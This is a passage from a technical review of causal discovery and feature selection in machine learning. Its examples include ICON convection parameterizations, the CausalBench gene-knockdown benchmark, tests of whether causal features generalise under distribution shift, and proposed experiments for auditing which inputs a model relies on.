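In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model to represent convection in ICON, a climate model developed in Germany. The most accurate on stored data was a U-Net, a network that combines fine and coarse patterns, but it performed poorly when coupled to ICON. The researchers did not use a discovery algorithm. Their SHAP results suggested that the U-Net relied on the amounts of rain and other precipitation already in the air, and they judged this dependence to be non-causal.

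*Toward Physically Consistent, Accurate and Stable Machine Learning-Based Convection Parameterizations for ICON* (Heuer, 2025) reports that the model retrained without those inputs was more stable and ran for 180 simulated days. It had smaller errors in extreme rainfall than the conventional formulas, but errors in average temperature and water vapour remained.

This procedure rightly used SHAP to learn about the network and knowledge of physics to help decide whether the reliance was correlational. Of these studies, this one is also the closest to an audit, because the researchers found the problem in a finished model. The improvement when coupled fits the idea that correlational reliance causes instability. But Kühbacher and colleagues conclude from the SPCAM results that the two are not closely related, since the version without selection was also stable.

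Longer simulations have since depended on other techniques. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a 20-year ICON run with a network trained on another climate model's data. The researchers kept ICON's conventional convection formulas running alongside the network and mixed the two according to the network's confidence. They also added noise to the inputs during training to make the network less sensitive to small errors. They didn't use causal discovery to select the inputs.

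*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes ten-year simulations that use a neural network for cloud microphysics, the processes that form droplets, ice and rain. The network learned from only 12 simulated days of detailed data, and its success depended on physical constraints and on testing it inside ICON. Its eight inputs include rain, snow and graupel (soft hail), because microphysics has to calculate effects such as falling rain evaporating or collecting droplets. The same variable can therefore be a cause in one parameterization and a misleading correlate in another, so a list of inputs approved for one task won't necessarily suit another.

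### An experiment that would separate the methods

SPCAM's storm simulation is a computer program, so researchers could measure the true causes of its outputs. They could save the state of a column, slightly raise the temperature at one level, hold the other 93 inputs and the storm's internal state fixed, and run the simulation for one time step. Repeating this for every input would show which inputs affect each of the 65 outputs and by how much.

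Testing all 94 inputs from 1,000 starting states would take 95,000 runs, including one for each state with no input changed. SPCAM performs about 393,000 such runs for every simulated day. Because storms are chaotic, researchers might need to repeat each run 100 times with tiny random differences and average the results. Even then, the test would take only about as much computation as 24 simulated days, far less than the three months of simulation used for training.

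The rest of the experiment would compare the selection methods under equal conditions:

1. Select the same number of inputs with PC1, lasso, the mask and random choice. Run PC1 and lasso both within columns and on all columns together.
2. Compare each selection with the measured effects, counting the real causes it missed and the inputs it kept that have no effect.
3. Train 20 sets of networks for each selection, and 20 with all 94 inputs, using different random starting weights.
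4. Change each network's inputs one at a time, as in the storm simulation, and compare its responses with the true effects.
5. Couple every set to the climate model for a year, and test it on the climate that is 4 K warmer.

Step 2 would show whether PC1 finds causes that lasso misses, or whether lasso's links to the stratosphere came from pooling the columns. Step 4 would measure correlational reliance directly, including in the networks that received all the inputs. If the PC1 networks were stable in step 5 more often than the lasso and random networks, that would be good evidence for causal selection. If all the sparse networks did equally well, the benefit would come from having fewer inputs, and the method that needs the least computation would be the best choice.

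## Evidence from gene experiments and from data collected elsewhere

Biologists can already do with genes what the proposed SPCAM experiment would do with temperatures. They use CRISPRi to turn down one gene in a living cell, then measure the activity of the others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used such data to check whether the edges that discovery algorithms infer match effects in real cells.

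The data cover two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1, with about 163,000 cells each. About 11,000 cells in each set are undisturbed controls. Each of the other cells has one gene turned down, from a set of 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. An algorithm receives either 80% of the cells or only the undisturbed cells within that 80%, and returns a list of arrows between genes.

Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues score the arrows mainly on the remaining 20% of cells:

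- **Mean Wasserstein distance:** For each arrow A → B, compare B's activity in cells where A is turned down with its activity in undisturbed cells. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the values in one group would have to move to match the other. A higher average over all the arrows is better.
- **False omission rate:** Pick random pairs for which the graph has no path from A to B, and test at the 5% level whether turning A down changes B. The rate is the share of pairs for which it does. Lower is better, though even a perfect graph would score about 5%.

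A method needs to do well on both measures, because a list containing only the strongest effect would have an excellent mean distance but omit nearly all the other effects. Neither measure separates direct effects from indirect ones. If A affects B only through a third gene, the arrow A → B still counts in the method's favour.

### Simple methods did best

Chevalley and colleagues combined the two measures to rank 12 methods. These are eight of them:

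| Method | Type | Uses knockdowns | Rank, K562 | Rank, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | Decision trees | No | 1 | 2 |
| Sortnregress | Sorts genes by variance, then regresses | No | 3 | 1 |
| DCDI-G | Smooth optimization, as in NOTEARS | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| PC | Constraint-based | No | 8 | 5 |
| GES | Score-based | No | 5 | 11 |
| GIES | GES adapted for interventions | Yes | 7 | 12 |
| NOTEARS (linear) | Smooth optimization | No | 6 | 8 |
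| DCDFG | Smooth optimization | Yes | 10 | 10 |

GRNBoost predicts each gene's activity from all the others and lists the most useful predictors, without trying to separate causes from correlates. It found the most interactions, but with low precision. Reisach and colleagues wrote sortnregress, a crude method, to show how much NOTEARS gained from the variances in simulated data. The success of sortnregress here suggests that variance gives some information about causal order in real cells too.

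GIES, which extends GES to use knockdown data, ranked below GES on both cell lines, even though knockdowns should in theory help a lot because they can distinguish graphs that fit undisturbed data equally well. No method's mean distance improved by 10% on both cell lines when the share of genes with knockdown data rose from 25% to 100%, although DCDI did improve on K562.

Part of the problem was that PC, GES, GIES and DCDI-G couldn't process all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran these methods on each group separately. A gene that affects two genes in another group then becomes a hidden common cause, which PC and GES assume doesn't exist. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because NOTEARS and DCDFG did process all the genes and still ranked between fourth and twelfth. Genes also regulate one another in feedback loops, which violates the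 assumption of acyclicity, and cells at different stages of the cell cycle differ in the expression of many genes at once.

A simpler way to use the knockdowns is to compare B in the training cells with and without A turned down, then list the pairs with the largest differences. This would probably score well, since the benchmark makes the same comparison on other cells from the same experiment. The method is the biological counterpart of ablating a feature in a network. A discovery algorithm would still be useful for genes that nobody has turned down, and for separating direct effects from indirect ones.

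### Later work on gene networks

Chevalley and colleagues also organized a public contest. Chevalley (2025), in *The CausalBench Challenge*, reports that the winning methods significantly improved on the earlier ones. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (2026) reports that empirical approaches developed for the benchmark beat theoretically founded causal models on it. The progress therefore gives little support to the guarantees behind PC or GES.

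Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, used the knockdowns more directly. Their method, inverse sparse regression, learned a network of 788 genes in K562 cells from the genes' responses to knockdowns. A linear system shows why an inverse is useful. If the matrix W holds the direct effects, the total effects are

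T = (I − W)⁻¹, so W = I − T⁻¹

Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5, and raising B by 1 raises C by 0.5. The total effect of A on C, measured by intervening on A, is then 0.25, but the entry for A and C in T⁻¹ is zero because A has no direct edge to C.

Other researchers have tried to replace missing knockdowns with predictions. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) added predicted knockdowns to real data before running some of the contest's best methods, and the false omission rate fell significantly. But Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, gave the predictions of four neural networks to four discovery algorithms and found that exaggerated effects made the recovered gene networks worse. Both results could be right, because the false omission rate counts only missing links. Exaggerated effects could lower it by adding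 links, including false ones.

### Do causes predict better in new places?

Researchers also hope that causal features will help models handle distribution shift. If the target responds to its causes the same way everywhere, a model that uses only those causes should keep working in a new place. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 classification tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes, voting and death in hospital. For each task, they trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others.

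They sorted the features using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they counted 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features added ones like obesity, which may be both a cause and an effect of diabetes. Six features, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

On all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original and the new setting. The broader causal set beat the narrow one on all 16. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between settings with all the features than with the narrow set. The narrow set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome. On the five tasks with known effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features improved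 accuracy in the new setting.

Causal discovery didn't help either. PC found causes of the target in only 4 of 14 tasks, and FCI in only 1. For unemployment, PC selected occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year, but weeks worked is more likely to be a result of unemployment than a cause. None of the feature sets selected by causal discovery did better than the broader causal set.

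This is strong evidence against using only the features that experts are sure are causes, but weaker evidence about true causes, because the narrow sets were chosen cautiously. For hospital mortality, the narrow set had 5 of 7,491 features and the broader one had 1,445.

Nastl and Hardt think the theory's assumptions rarely hold in such data. They also suggest that if the settings contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier for one is the best for all. That is true if the proportions differ only by features, but it can fail if they also differ by outcome. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile have high incomes in one state. If another state has twice as many low earners per high earner with that profile as the first, the share with high incomes is 43% there, and the best guess changes from high income to low.

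### When a correlate stands in for a missing cause

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models did worst by comparison. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most, while for many of the other features it hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that the data lacked some common causes.

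Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show how a missing cause can produce this pattern. In their example, the target Y has a measured cause C and an unmeasured cause U. A third variable, S, doesn't affect Y but contains information about U:

Y = U + C + noise, and S = U − C + noise

U, C and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best prediction from C alone is C. With S as well, it is 1.5C + 0.5S, because S + C is a noisy measurement of U. If we fit both models on the original data and then change one thing at a time, the mean squared errors are:

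| Change in the new data | Model with C only | Model with C and S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| C becomes more variable | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of U rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| U gains extra variance of 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| S gains extra noise of variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

The model restricted to a true cause does worse in every row but the last. In the third and fourth rows, its error also grows more, even though the equation for Y hasn't changed. The change in U alters the relation between C and Y, and S reflects part of that change. S becomes harmful only when its own noise increases by more than 2.

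Zuo and Wang's method is meant to detect which kind of change has happened. It uses data from many environments to learn how summaries of the features, such as their variances and correlations, relate to how well each set of features predicts. In a new environment, it computes those summaries and uses them to choose a set, without needing labels. This can't always work, because C and S have exactly the same distribution in the last two rows, but S helps in one and hurts in the other.

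The method improved predictions only modestly. On bike rentals in Washington, where each day counted as an environment, its error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four weather variables. Invariant causal prediction found no stable set of variables, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. A model that adjusted all its weights to each day did best, at 30.4. On census incomes in 51 states and territories, the error fell from 0.617 to 0.614, a small change compared with the variation between groups of states.

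### CAFE and the American census

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a success for causal discovery on similar census data. The CAFE system runs NOTEARS on the features and the target, then sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three learning agents combine features into new ones, for example by multiplying two of them. The agents receive a larger reward for improvements that use the supposed causes, but they can still use every feature.

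Malarkkan and colleagues compared CAFE with the original features and with GRFG, a system that builds features in a similar way without a causal graph. The scores are F1 before and after each shift, with the share retained in brackets:

| Task and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 to 0.69 (84.8%) | 0.81 to 0.63 (77.9%) | 0.80 to 0.74 (92.2%) |
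| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 to 0.67 (82.3%) | 0.75 to 0.39 (52.2%) | 0.80 to 0.76 (95.2%) |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 to 0.60 (86.8%) | 0.76 to 0.37 (49.0%) | 0.79 to 0.72 (91.4%) |

CAFE had the best score after all three shifts, although it started slightly below the original features in the first two. We can't tell how much of its advantage came from the causal graph, because CAFE and GRFG differ in other ways. On other datasets, Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the causal groups with random groups of the same size. Compared with random groups, causal groups improved scores by 5–12% and groups based on correlation improved them by 2–6%. Running the same comparison on the census shifts would show whether the graph was responsible there.

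Even if the graph was responsible, its arrows could be wrong. NOTEARS is sensitive to the scale of the variables, and CAFE doesn't routinely put its inputs on a common scale. The graph could still be a useful rough guide, since the agents can ignore it when it doesn't improve validation scores.

CAFE's advantage also shrank when the assumptions failed. In a simulated industrial dataset, its lead over GRFG was 4.3% with one true cause hidden and 1.2% with three hidden. In another test, the advantage disappeared when the target's response to its causes changed a lot.

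These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's. Nastl and Hardt removed the features that weren't clearly causes, so their models lost useful information about causes that nobody had measured. CAFE kept all the features and used the graph only to decide which combinations to try first. Zuo and Wang's example shows why keeping a correlate often helps but can hurt if the correlate becomes less reliable. A census rarely measures every cause of someone's income, and most of the useful correlations may hold from one state to another.

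### Why accuracy under shift can't measure reliance

A large drop in accuracy is not a reliable sign that a model relies on correlates, as the earlier models A and B show. In that example, C causes Y, and S is a noisy copy of C. Model A uses both C and S, while model B uses only C.

A's mean squared error rises from 1.25 to 1.75 at a hospital where S has lost its link to C. But B's error can rise to the same level at a hospital where S is unchanged and the noise in the labels has a variance of 1.75 instead of 1, so a rise in error doesn't by itself show that a model depends on S. Similarly, the climate networks with inputs selected by PC1 still did poorly in a warmer climate.

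Good accuracy at another hospital is no better as evidence of which features a model depends on. If that hospital measures S without noise, S equals C there and A's error falls to 1. But A still relies on S as much as before, and would still do worse wherever S was no longer correlated with C. Similarly, a model can pass tests in many states or hospitals if the correlation it uses holds in all of them.

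A shift can show whether a model relies on S only if nothing else changes. An auditor can create such a shift by replacing S with random values in the model's input and leaving everything else, including the labels, unchanged. This tests whether the model relies on S, but not whether S causes the target.

Researchers could use the gene data to test both, and to test causal discovery at the same time:

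1. Train a network on undisturbed cells to predict the activity of gene B from the other genes.
2. Change gene A in the network's input, within the range seen in undisturbed cells, and hold the other inputs fixed. A change in the prediction shows that the network relies on A.
3. Compare B in real cells with and without A turned down. If a sufficiently large sample shows no change in B, A probably doesn't cause B, so the network's reliance on A is correlational. If B does change, the effect may still run through other genes.
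4. Repeat this for every gene that has knockdown data. Then run FCI and lasso on the network's inputs and predictions for undisturbed cells, and check which method better identifies the genes that the network relies on.

Step 4 would be the decisive comparison because it checks each method against measured reliance instead of accuracy or plausibility. If FCI were more reliable than lasso at identifying the genes the model depends on, that would be good evidence for using causal discovery when an auditor can't rerun the model. If lasso did equally well, the auditor could use it instead and avoid most of the computation.
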